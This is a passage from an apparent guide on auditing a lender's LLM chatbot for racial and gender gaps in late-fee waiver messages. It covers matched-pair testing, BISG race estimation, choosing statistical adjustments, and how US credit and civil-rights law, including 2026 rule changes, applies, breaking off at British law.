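Testing a model without the company's instructions can hide a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four open models instructed to avoid bias showed gaps of less than 2% with simple hiring prompts, but substantial gaps when the prompt also described a real company and its culture. Adding a description of Meta produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in three leading commercial models. The gaps favored Black and female candidates. The null results from short prompts therefore may not apply to a lender whose instructions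 run to several pages.

Results also depend on how the test is designed. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit tools to ten models. Every tool found bias, but their rankings of the models matched no better than chance. Models tended to favor women when the test forced a choice, and to reproduce stereotypes when they could write freely. *Position* (2026), which argues that many fairness failures are problems of evaluation, reached opposite verdicts on the same model by changing only the family of prompts. A lender shouldn't pick a chatbot because it scored best on a general fairness benchmark, or assume that fair yes-or-no decisions mean fair messages.

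### Gaps that averages miss

Suppose the chatbot threatens a lawsuit in 20 of 2,000 messages to customers with Black-sounding names and 4 of 2,000 messages to customers with white-sounding names, a fivefold difference. If threats score 5 on a pressure scale from 1 to 5 and all other messages score 2, the average scores are 2.030 and 2.006. That gap of 0.024 would look negligible.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for rare differences of this kind in nearly a million résumé summaries. They had four older models summarize each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Each summary had three sentences stating facts and a fourth assessing how well the applicant fitted the job. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

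To find extreme differences, researchers ran each request twice with the same name and measured how much the fourth sentence changed, for example in how strongly it presented the applicant as taking charge. They used the largest 5% of these changes to set a cutoff, then counted how often changing the name produced a difference beyond it. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened about as often as with repeated runs. It happened more often for the three open models, especially in some comparisons involving Hispanic-sounding and Asian-sounding names. In one pair of summaries for a chief executive's job, the one with an Asian woman's name included "the ability to direct staff", while the one with a Black man's name included "staff management".

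Such wording affected later decisions. Nghiem and colleagues had two models rate applicants' fit for the job on a scale from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini rated applicants from the original résumé, its ratings for the eight names differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases. The share rose to 14.0% when it used only the assessment sentence written by Gemma, although no group did better on average. With the full summary, the share was 5.9%, so the factual sentences removed most of the instability.

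Most of this instability was not specific to race or gender. Between 72% and 88% of the cases in which a new name caused an extreme change were also unstable when the name stayed the same. The instability is therefore poor evidence of discrimination, but a borrower who loses $30 because of random variation still has a reasonable complaint. The lender can check for it at little expense, without using customers' identities, by running each request twice and having a person review the cases in which the two replies differ greatly. This check won't find cases like the lawsuit threats, where the extremes fall mostly on one group, so the auditor should also count extreme messages by group.

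### A protocol for the audit

An audit's results apply only to the system tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit of investment decisions three times over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers gave zero to six months' notice of changes, so an annual audit could be out of date for most of the year.

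A company or an outside auditor could proceed in this order:

1. **Write the plan.** Name one main comparison, choose the margin below which a gap would be acceptable, and list every other comparison.
2. **Run a pilot.** Use a few replies to many names and requests to estimate how much results vary between them. Then calculate how many of each the audit needs to detect a gap as large as the margin.
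3. **Build the test set.** Give both groups the same requests, use the company's full instructions where possible, and randomize the order of requests and of any side-by-side comparisons.
4. **Add the controls.** Include a placebo comparison, repeat some requests under the same name, and plant a gap as large as the margin in a separate run. If the audit misses the planted gap, enlarge or repair it before going on.
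5. **Collect and code the replies.** Record the model version and the date with each one. Keep refusals and unreadable replies in the count, and check that both groups still have the same mix of requests.
6. **Analyze the main comparison.** Allow for clustering by name and request, and report the gap with its confidence interval.
7. **Apply the equivalence test.** Report whether the audit found a gap, showed that any gap is smaller than the margin, or was inconclusive. A gap can be both real and smaller than the margin.
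8. **Analyze the other comparisons.** Correct for their number, and confirm any surprising result with new names and requests.
9. **Check the extremes.** Count the harshest and most generous messages in each group, and read the matched pairs that differ most.
10. **Repeat the audit after changes.** Run it again when the provider changes the model or the company changes its instructions, and rerun a small fixed set of requests every week to catch changes that nobody announced.

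## Measuring gaps among real customers

A matched-pair audit alone can't show disparate impact because it keeps the request fixed, while real groups may differ in what they ask for, how they write and which products they hold. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method misses any bias that comes from differences between groups in writing style or topic.

### The effect of a cue and the total gap

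The effect of a cue is how much the outcome changes when the auditor changes only that cue. The total gap is the difference between what two groups of customers receive based on their actual requests and accounts.

Suppose the lender's chatbot ignores names. It waives 80% of late fees on credit cards and 30% of those on personal loans, and white customers' requests are more often about cards:

| | Card fees waived | Loan fees waived | All fees waived |
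|---|---|---|---|
| White customers | 560 of 700 (80%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |
| Black customers | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Changing the name on any of these requests would change nothing, so the effect of the name is zero, but the total gap is 15 points.

Names can also affect who gets a waiver even when the total gap is zero. Suppose the chatbot grants waivers for 80% of white customers' card requests and 30% of their loan requests, but because of their names, Black customers get 70% and 20%. If 70% of Black customers' requests are about cards and the rest about loans, while white customers' requests are split evenly, both groups get waivers 55% of the time. Only a matched-pair audit would reveal the effect of the names.

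### Defining the outcome

Measuring the total gap requires analyzing the message logs together with the account records, which the lender will usually have to do itself or hire someone to do.

A clear outcome to measure would be whether the billing system credited the late fee within 30 days of the customer's first request. The lender should count each fee once, because otherwise a customer who gets a waiver on her third request will be counted as two refusals and one success.

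The lender also has to choose between counting waivers per request and per fee charged. Suppose half of the white customers who are charged a late fee ask for a waiver, but only 30% of the Black customers do, and the chatbot grants 60% of requests from both groups. There is no gap per request, but 30 of every 100 white customers charged a fee get their money back, compared with 18 of every 100 Black customers. The chatbot may not cause this gap, but the lender should check whether its other messages tell some customers more often than others that they can ask for a waiver.

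### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with credit, although home mortgages are an exception. Lenders therefore often estimate race instead. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a report from the US consumer finance regulator, explains a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses Bayes' rule to combine a surname *s* and an area *g* into a probability for each racial or ethnic group *r*:

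P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum covers all six groups in the census data. The report's example is a person named Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of group living in California | Product | Probability for a Smith in California |
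|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.34 ÷ 8.06, or 16.6%. The address lowers the estimate from 22.2%, based on the surname alone, because California is home to about 12% of the US adults in the census data but only 6% of the Black adults. The CFPB used much smaller areas than states, usually census block groups.

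The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. The estimated probability that an applicant was Black had a correlation of 0.70 with reported race, compared with 0.58 for estimates based on address alone and 0.40 for those based on surname alone. For American Indians and Alaska Natives the correlation was only 0.06, so a lender can't use this method to measure how its chatbot treats them.

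### Errors in the estimates

BISG relies on the makeup of the general population, which may differ from that of a company's customers. Mortgage applicants are disproportionately white, and the method overestimated the number of Black applicants in the CFPB's sample by 20% (14,262 compared with 11,871). NADA, the US car dealers' association, cites a study that put the overestimate at 41%. Dealers had an interest in discrediting the method, but the CFPB's figures also show an overestimate.

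The method also can't classify everyone. The CFPB dropped 12% of its sample, almost entirely because the census list includes only surnames that at least 100 people share. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that this cutoff excludes many minority surnames, so the customers a lender drops won't be a random sample.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. It would be less accurate if, for example, Black people named Jones were especially likely to live in one neighborhood. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces this problem by using voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

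Some analysts count a customer as a member of a group only if the estimated probability that they belong to it is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, analysts using this rule would have counted 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39%. Those counted would mostly be people whose surname or neighborhood is strongly associated with being Black, and a chatbot may treat them differently from other Black customers.

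The CFPB used the probabilities directly instead. A customer with a 70% probability of being Black adds 0.7 to the count of Black customers. The waiver rate for Black customers is the sum of these probabilities for everyone who got a waiver, divided by the sum for everyone who asked for one.

This can still give the wrong gap. Suppose all of the lender's customers are either Black or white, and half of them each have a 90% probability of being Black while the other half each have a 10% probability. In both halves, the chatbot waives the fee for 70% of white customers and 50% of Black customers. The overall waiver rate is then 52% in the first half and 68% in the second. The estimated rate for Black customers is 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 68% = 53.6%, and for white customers it is 66.4%. The estimated gap is therefore 12.8 points, but the real gap is 20 points.

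Estimates of disparities can also be too high. In internal documents, CFPB officials acknowledged that the bureau's method might overestimate disparities in car loans, according to F&I Magazine's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the standard calculation works only if race is unrelated to the outcome among customers with the same surname, location and other recorded traits. It proposes BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among customers with the same race, location and other recorded traits.

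Which assumption is more plausible depends on the chatbot's input. If the input includes surnames, the chatbot may respond to "Washington" directly, which would violate BIRDiE's assumption. If the input includes no names but the chatbot responds to dialect, it may treat a Black and a white customer differently even if they share a surname and a street, which would violate the standard assumption. A lender that isn't sure which assumption is more plausible should report both estimates.

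Customers' own answers are better than any estimate, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on health care data, calls them the gold standard. A company that is legally allowed to ask could survey a sample of its customers and use the answers to check how far off its estimates are.

### Deciding what to adjust for

Some differences between customers justify different outcomes. If the lender's policy is to waive a first late fee but not a fourth, it should compare customers with the same number of late payments. It can calculate the gap for each number and then average the gaps, using the same weights for both groups, or fit a regression that controls for the number of late payments.

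Companies and regulators often disagree about which differences count. NADA complained that the CFPB ignored legitimate reasons for discounts on car loans, such as matching a competitor's offer or clearing a slow-selling model. Orrick (2014), a law firm, noted that the CFPB's report did not list the controls the bureau used to compare similar borrowers. The Chicago Fed lists default risk, negotiating skill and discrimination as possible causes of gaps in car loan rates. A chatbot that gives in to customers who argue rewards negotiating skill, so adjusting for how hard customers argue would hide any resulting gap.

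Adjusting for dialect can hide a racial gap caused by how the chatbot treats dialect. Suppose the chatbot waives the fee for 62% of requests in standard English and 42% of those in AAVE, whoever writes them. If a quarter of Black customers and no white customers write in AAVE, the waiver rates will be 62% for white customers and 0.75 × 62% + 0.25 × 42% = 57% for Black customers. Once the lender adjusts for dialect, the gap is zero. This is accurate in that the chatbot treats Black and white customers alike when they write the same way. But Black customers still get fewer waivers, because the chatbot grants fewer to people who write in AAVE.

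A politeness score from a model creates the same problem in a less obvious way. Like emotion software, a politeness model could score messages in AAVE incorrectly, so adjusting for its scores would partly adjust for dialect. Even an accurate score would be a poor control if the lender's policy doesn't base waivers on politeness. The score may also reflect the chatbot's behavior, because a customer may become rude after an unfair refusal.

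| Difference between customers | Adjust for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier late payments | Yes, if the policy uses them | They may help predict whether she will pay late again |
| Type of product | Report the gap both ways | The rule for each product may be what causes the harm |
| Dialect | Not in the main result | It may be how the gap arises |
| Politeness score | No | The score may be biased, and politeness isn't a reason for a waiver |
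| Number of messages | No | The chatbot's earlier replies affect it |

After reporting a gap, the lender can still use dialect to explain it. In the example, the unadjusted gap shows how much Black customers lose, and the gap adjusted for dialect shows that the lender needs to fix how the chatbot handles AAVE.

### Summarizing the gap

With waiver rates of 62% and 57%, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 57 ÷ 62, or 0.92. The lender should report both with a margin of error that accounts for chance and for uncertainty in the estimates of customers' race.

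People often compare such a ratio with 0.8, a threshold from employment guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

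Furth-Matzkin's study of returns at Chicago stores shows why the exceptions are needed. Black testers received immediate refunds at 0.22 times the rate of white testers, but that figure is based on only about a dozen refunds. They received concessions of any kind at just under 0.80 times the white testers' rate, based on far more cases.

The late-fee ratio of 0.92 is well above four-fifths, but at a large lender a five-point gap could still mean thousands fewer waivers a year for Black borrowers. With a white rate of 62%, the Black rate could fall to 49.6% before the ratio dropped below 0.8.

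The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts waivers or refusals. If the chatbot granted 99% of white customers' requests and 95% of Black customers', the ratio of waiver rates would be 0.96, but Black customers would be refused five times as often.

The guidelines may not remain in force even for employment. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rely on an unconstitutional reading of the law. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Whether a customer can sue a lender over disparate impact is a separate question.

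Tone scores have no natural unit, so the lender can divide the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation of the scores. If warmth averages 3.9 out of 5 in replies to white customers and 3.7 in replies to Black customers, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, the standardized difference is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reply to a white customer is warmer than about 60% of replies to Black customers. An inconsistent LLM judge adds random variation to the scores, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the standardized difference even if the gap between the averages stays the same, so the lender should report the raw averages too.

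### Protecting customers' data

A log analysis uses private messages, names, addresses and estimates of customers' race. The lender can limit the privacy risk by estimating race first and then deleting the names and addresses from the file its analysts use. It should also keep the estimates out of the account record, where the chatbot might read them and gain a new cue to the customer's identity.

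Messages often contain personal details. Eloundou and colleagues removed identifying information from private chats before GPT-4o analyzed them, and published only overall statistics from them. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from public collections of chats. Similarly, a lender could illustrate its findings with invented requests rather than customers' messages. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because someone might recognize a customer.

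### Retesting after a fix

If the lender stops sending the customer's name to the chatbot, its next step should be to repeat the matched-pair audit, changing the name in the account as before. If the replies still differ by group, the name may be reaching the model another way, such as through an email address, a signature or a saved memory.

Even if the audit now finds no difference, the total gap may remain. Harvey and colleagues point out that customers may not state their identity, but they always write in some dialect. In the AAVE example, names never affected the chatbot's responses, so hiding them would leave the waiver rates at 62% and 57%.

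Comparing the logs from before and after the change could mislead the lender. The mix of customers may have changed, or the provider may have updated the model. If the lender acted because one month's gap was unusually large, the next month's would probably be smaller even without a fix. It is safer to hide the name in a random half of conversations for several weeks:

| | White customers | Black customers | Gap |
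|---|---|---|---|
| Name shown | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Name hidden | 62% | 57% | 5 points |

Here, hiding the name removes three points of the gap and leaves five. The lender could then try having a model rewrite every request in plain standard English before the chatbot decides. A similar step reversed some gaps in Priest's study, so the lender should test this fix separately and check that the rewriting doesn't drop facts that support a waiver. The lender should also look at each group's waiver rate, because a chatbot could close the gap by refusing more white customers without granting more waivers to Black customers.

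## When a different message breaks the law

A gap between two groups' messages can be lawful even when every statistical check confirms that it is real. Yet Britain's highest court once found unlawful discrimination in a difference of 75 pence. Whether a gap is unlawful depends on whether a law covers the message, whether that law requires intent, and how much harm it requires. In the United States, the late fee is one of the easier cases, because credit law covers far more of what a company writes to its customers than the laws on shops, airlines or phone contracts.

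### What US credit law covers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids creditors from discriminating against an applicant in "any aspect of a credit transaction". At first it covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law.

A borrower who asks about a late fee still counts as an applicant under Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under the Act, because its definition includes anyone who has received credit. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* extends the ban to "all dealings, without exception" between a creditor and an applicant, including the administration of accounts and the treatment of late payers. The CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, also lists servicing and collection. A lender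 who claimed that the borrower stopped being an applicant once she had her loan would have to argue that Regulation B goes further than the statute, which defines an applicant as a person who applies for credit. Even under the statute, a borrower who requests a payment plan might qualify, because the definition includes people who ask to renew or continue their credit.

The commentary gives four examples of disparate treatment, and each resembles something that the chatbot could do:

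| Example in the commentary | Similar difference in the late-fee replies |
|---|---|
| A creditor gives men more comprehensive information than similar women | Only Emily Walsh learns that she can move her due date |
| A creditor tells minority applicants only about "subprime" and similar products | Lakisha Washington hears only about a payment plan with interest |
| A creditor asks a minority applicant for more documents | Only Washington has to send a letter from her employer |
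| A creditor relaxes its credit standards only for a nonminority applicant | Only Walsh gets the waiver |

The last match is only approximate because a fee waiver isn't a credit standard, but the general rule covers waivers anyway. None of the examples is about tone.

According to the commentary, disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". The same sentence appears in the CFPB's version (2023), published three years before the agency rewrote other parts of the regulation. A creditor can defend a difference in treatment by giving a legitimate reason that isn't a pretext, such as Washington's three earlier late payments. In a matched-pair audit the two accounts are identical, so the lender has no such reason.

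The Act sets no minimum loss. In Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker who challenges a job transfer has to show some harm, but the harm doesn't have to be significant. The Court relied on the words "discriminate against", which ECOA also uses, so a borrower could reasonably argue that $30 is enough. She could also seek punitive damages of up to $10,000.

### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

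From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A creditor could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably do so. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April and in force since July 21, removed this test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt a group.

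Under the old version of the regulation, a lender that waived late fees only for borrowers on automatic payment might have had to justify the disadvantage to Black borrowers. The borrowers' case was never certain, because the regulation linked the effects test to decisions about creditworthiness. Under the new version, they would have to show that the lender chose automatic payment as a stand-in for race. In the CFPB's view, a chatbot that grants fewer waivers to people who write in AAVE would probably be lawful too, if nobody intended the result.

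The CFPB's main reason is the wording of ECOA. In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court found such wording in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and contains no similar phrase.

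The plaintiffs challenging the rule in court disagree. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the job discrimination case that established the idea. The CFPB replies that Griggs used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, which makes the wording weak evidence.

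When the CFPB proposed the rule, several people raised a better objection. The Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgage lending has no wording about consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it includes disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the section's exemption for appraisers would be pointless unless disparate impact applied, and that ECOA has no such exemption. The two laws do differ in this way, but the Court said so little about the wording of the mortgage section that nobody can be sure how much the exemption mattered.

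The two sides also disagree about the Act's history. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB gives that report less weight than the Act's text. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Failed bills are weak evidence, however, because legislators may reject or ignore a bill for many reasons.

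Finally, the CFPB argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider race when they set policies, which may be unconstitutional. It also argues that this fear discourages useful innovations, including AI models that could expand access to credit. The plaintiffs reply that the agency gave no example of such racial balancing in five decades, and that credit isn't zero-sum, since a lender can remove an unnecessary barrier for everyone. This argument fits late fees well, because waiving one borrower's fee doesn't require the lender to charge another.

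### Messages that discourage an application

Regulation B also protects people who haven't applied yet. The old version forbade statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying, and its commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The new version covers only words and images. They are unlawful if the creditor knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect to be refused credit or offered worse terms because of a protected characteristic.

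The CFPB describes the new ban as one on statements of intent to discriminate, but its text is slightly broader and keeps the words "or should know", which industry groups had asked the agency to delete. The commentary also still forbids telling an applicant who mentions that he is retired not to bother applying. A chatbot that sent such a message would therefore put its lender at risk even if no employee had approved it, especially if earlier tests had produced similar replies.

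Subtler steering is now much harder to challenge. Suppose a lender's chatbot invites Walsh to apply for a credit card and sends Washington a link to a budgeting course. Under the new commentary, encouraging one group can't count as discouraging another, and creditors may suggest that people improve their financial literacy. Washington would do better to argue that she got worse information than Walsh. One of the commentary's examples of disparate treatment involves people who have only asked about a lender's mortgages. But a court might decide that someone who asks a question isn't an applicant.

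The complaint describes a matched-pair study of this kind of steering, published by the CFPB and the Justice Department in November 2024. Black and white testers posed as well-qualified small business owners in 100 visits to 23 financial institutions. The lenders gave the Black testers less encouragement and steered them more often toward products they hadn't requested. Such differences no longer count as illegal discouragement unless the lender's words suggest that race would affect the credit decision.

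The CFPB says that broad readings of the old ban had discouraged lenders from speaking freely and from making ordinary decisions about where to advertise or open branches. The plaintiffs object that the CFPB offered no data to support this. The new list of permitted statements includes support for the police and advice to check a neighborhood's crime statistics. Some commenters noted that the list closely resembles what Townstone, a mortgage lender, had said before the CFPB sued it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in that case that the old ban was consistent with ECOA. The CFPB and Townstone later asked the trial judge to undo their $105,000 settlement, but he refused, according to National Mortgage News' *Judge rejects CFPB motion to undo redlining settlement*.

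### The lawsuits over the new rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its case in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, together with another nonprofit and two companies that test lending for discrimination. Besides their legal arguments, the plaintiffs object to how the CFPB made the rule. The agency allowed 32 days for comments, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and received about 64,500, most of them opposed. The plaintiffs also argue that Russell Vought, who signed the rule, had no lawful authority to run the agency.

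The nonprofits and the two companies must first show that the rule harms them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the nonprofits must prove that the rule directly interfered with their core activities and drained their resources. The companies may have an easier time, since they say lenders have already cut back on their services.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so creditors must follow the new rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the loser to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB on disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers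 filed a second challenge in federal court in Boston on October 29.

In the meantime, a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim, because courts decide for themselves what the Act means. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows such claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted them and two have assumed without deciding that they are possible. But the Act protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. If the plaintiffs win in 2027, the ruling might therefore do little for people who lost money in 2026.

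### Whether a lender's own audit can be used against it

Companies asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate customers' race to check their own compliance with ECOA, as BISG does from surnames and addresses. The agency declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The plaintiffs warn that lenders will stop looking for disparate impact for fear that regulators will treat any correction as disparate treatment.

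That fear is more reasonable for some corrections than for others. A lender would be using race directly if it raised waivers only for customers it believes to be Black, whereas hiding names from its chatbot treats every borrower the same way.

If a lender tests itself and corrects any likely violation, Regulation B makes the test results privileged, which means that regulators and applicants generally can't obtain them. But the test has to produce information that the lender's files don't already contain. A matched-pair audit qualifies because it creates new conversations. An analysis of old message logs doesn't qualify, so a lender can't count on keeping the results private and should get legal advice before it begins one.

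The 2026 rule also removed a reference to prospective applicants from the list of people who can't obtain self-test results. The CFPB said it intended no change in substance. State attorneys general objected that lenders would test less if people who never applied could use the results against them.

### Refunds, discounts and other contracts

An airline refund or a discount on a phone plan usually isn't credit. The broadest federal law that might apply is Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. Since 1991 it has also covered the benefits and terms of an existing contract. It protects against discrimination by race, including ancestry and ethnic background, but not by sex or age.

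A plaintiff suing under Section 1981 must show intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court held in General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania (1982). In Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media (2020), the Court added that she must show but-for cause, meaning that she would not have suffered the loss if her race had been different.

When a chatbot's replies vary, it is hard for one customer to prove that discrimination changed the reply she got. Suppose an audit finds that a company grants refunds for 62% of requests with white-sounding names and 57% of those with Black-sounding names. Of every 100 requests in the second group, the company refuses 43. If we assume that a Black-sounding name never helps, it would have refused 38 of those 43 under a white-sounding name too, so the name made the difference in only 5, or about 12%. A customer who has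 to show that she was more likely than not refused because of race would lose, even though the company's overall discrimination is clear.

She could argue instead that the worse odds are themselves the injury. The Comcast decision left open whether Section 1981 protects only the outcome of a deal or also the process that leads to it. In a separate opinion, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that it protects both.

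Section 1981 claims over bad service are also hard to win. Some courts ask whether the customer received service in a "markedly hostile" manner that a reasonable person would find objectively discriminatory. A federal district court in Maryland developed this test in Callwood v. Dave & Buster's (2000), a restaurant case, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted it a year later. Under the test, a claim is stronger if the company's conduct was so far outside business norms, or so contrary to its own financial interest, that discrimination is the natural explanation. Other courts are stricter. In Hammond v. Kmart (2013), a Black customer said that a store employee had made racist remarks to her, but the First Circuit rejected her claim because she had completed her transaction. A court that follows Hammond would also reject a claim from a customer who completed a purchase but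 didn't get a "thank you" in a message.

A refused refund is a more concrete loss, but the company may argue that nobody has a right to an exception. The stores in Furth-Matzkin's study could have refused every return without a receipt. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about jobs in Hishon v. King & Spalding (1984), where it held that an employer can't discriminate in giving out a benefit, even one it didn't have to offer. The same reasoning should apply to a company that makes exceptions mostly for white customers.

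The federal law on public accommodations, Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, adds little protection. It covers hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment, but not most shops or banks. It doesn't forbid sex discrimination, and a private plaintiff can get a court order but no damages. It might apply to a hotel's chatbot, though courts have disagreed about how far laws written for physical places extend to online services.

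### Mortgages and housing

If the late fee is on a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act also applies. It forbids discrimination in the terms of home loans because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin, or having children in the household. A separate provision bans statements about the sale or rental of a home that indicate a preference based on any of these characteristics. Courts generally ask how an ordinary reader would understand such a statement, so a landlord's chatbot could break this rule without anyone intending it.

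Disparate impact can still violate this Act. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules, which date from 2013, and a later HUD notice still describes the removal as a proposal. HUD has also said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Repealing the rules would leave the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in place, so borrowers and tenants could still sue over disparate impact.

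Under that decision, a statistical gap isn't enough, and the plaintiff also has to identify the policy that causes it. For a chatbot, the policy might be an instruction in its system prompt or the decision to use a model that handles some dialects badly. An audit that finds a gap but not its source may not satisfy a court.

### State law

Most states have their own public accommodations laws, and many cover more businesses and more groups than federal law does. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles customers to full and equal services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and the state's supreme court has applied it to online businesses. Except in disability cases, a customer generally has to prove that the discrimination was intentional. But a customer who wins can collect at least $4,000 for each violation, however small her loss, so discrimination over a $30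 waiver could become expensive for a company with many customers.

Some states also recognize disparate impact. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply it to lending and public accommodations, among other areas. The California Civil Rights Department opposed HUD's repeal in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026). A lender that operates nationally therefore can't stop checking for disparate impact just because the CFPB has. Several industry groups made the same point to the CFPB when they supported its rule.

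### When a name changes the reply and nobody intended it

Suppose an audit using hundreds of names shows that a lender's chatbot waives fewer fees for customers with Black-sounding names. No employee wanted this result or knew about it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the lender treated these customers differently because of race.

The argument for saying yes starts with City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), which concerned higher pension contributions for women. The Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently but for her sex, and a matched-pair audit tests nearly the same thing for race. ECOA's commentary also doesn't require conscious intent. If a human employee waived more fees for white customers without realizing it, the lender would be liable, and it shouldn't escape liability by replacing the employee with software.

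The case for saying no is that a name isn't a race. On this view, a name is a neutral criterion, which the CFPB's new commentary treats as unlawful only if someone designed or applied it to intentionally help or hurt a group. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that an intentional decision is one made because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. In Mobley v. Workday (2024), a judge in California similarly dismissed a claim of intentional discrimination against a maker of AI hiring software because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the company meant to discriminate. She allowed a disparate-impact claim to go ahead.

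For credit, the first answer seems better. Nobody at the lender chose names as a criterion for waiving fees, and names have no legitimate bearing on the decision, so it is hard to call the result a neutral policy. The CFPB also kept the sentence about conscious intent when it rewrote the commentary around it. But no court appears to have decided how that sentence fits with the new one about proxies. Under Section 1981, which requires purposeful discrimination, the lender has the stronger argument.

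Customers have a harder case to make when a chatbot treats them differently because of their dialect. If the chatbot reacts only to the wording of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), as one model that Tonneau and colleagues tested may have done, the customer would have to claim disparate impact.

Under Feeney, knowing about a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it. But if an audit shows that sending names to the chatbot causes harm and the lender keeps sending them, it will struggle to explain why, and a jury could infer intent from the lack of an explanation.

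### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 covers anyone who provides a service to the public, so it applies to the late fee, the airline refund and the phone discount. A provider must not give a customer worse quality, worse terms or a less favorable manner of service because of a protected characteristic, and "manner" can include the tone of a message.

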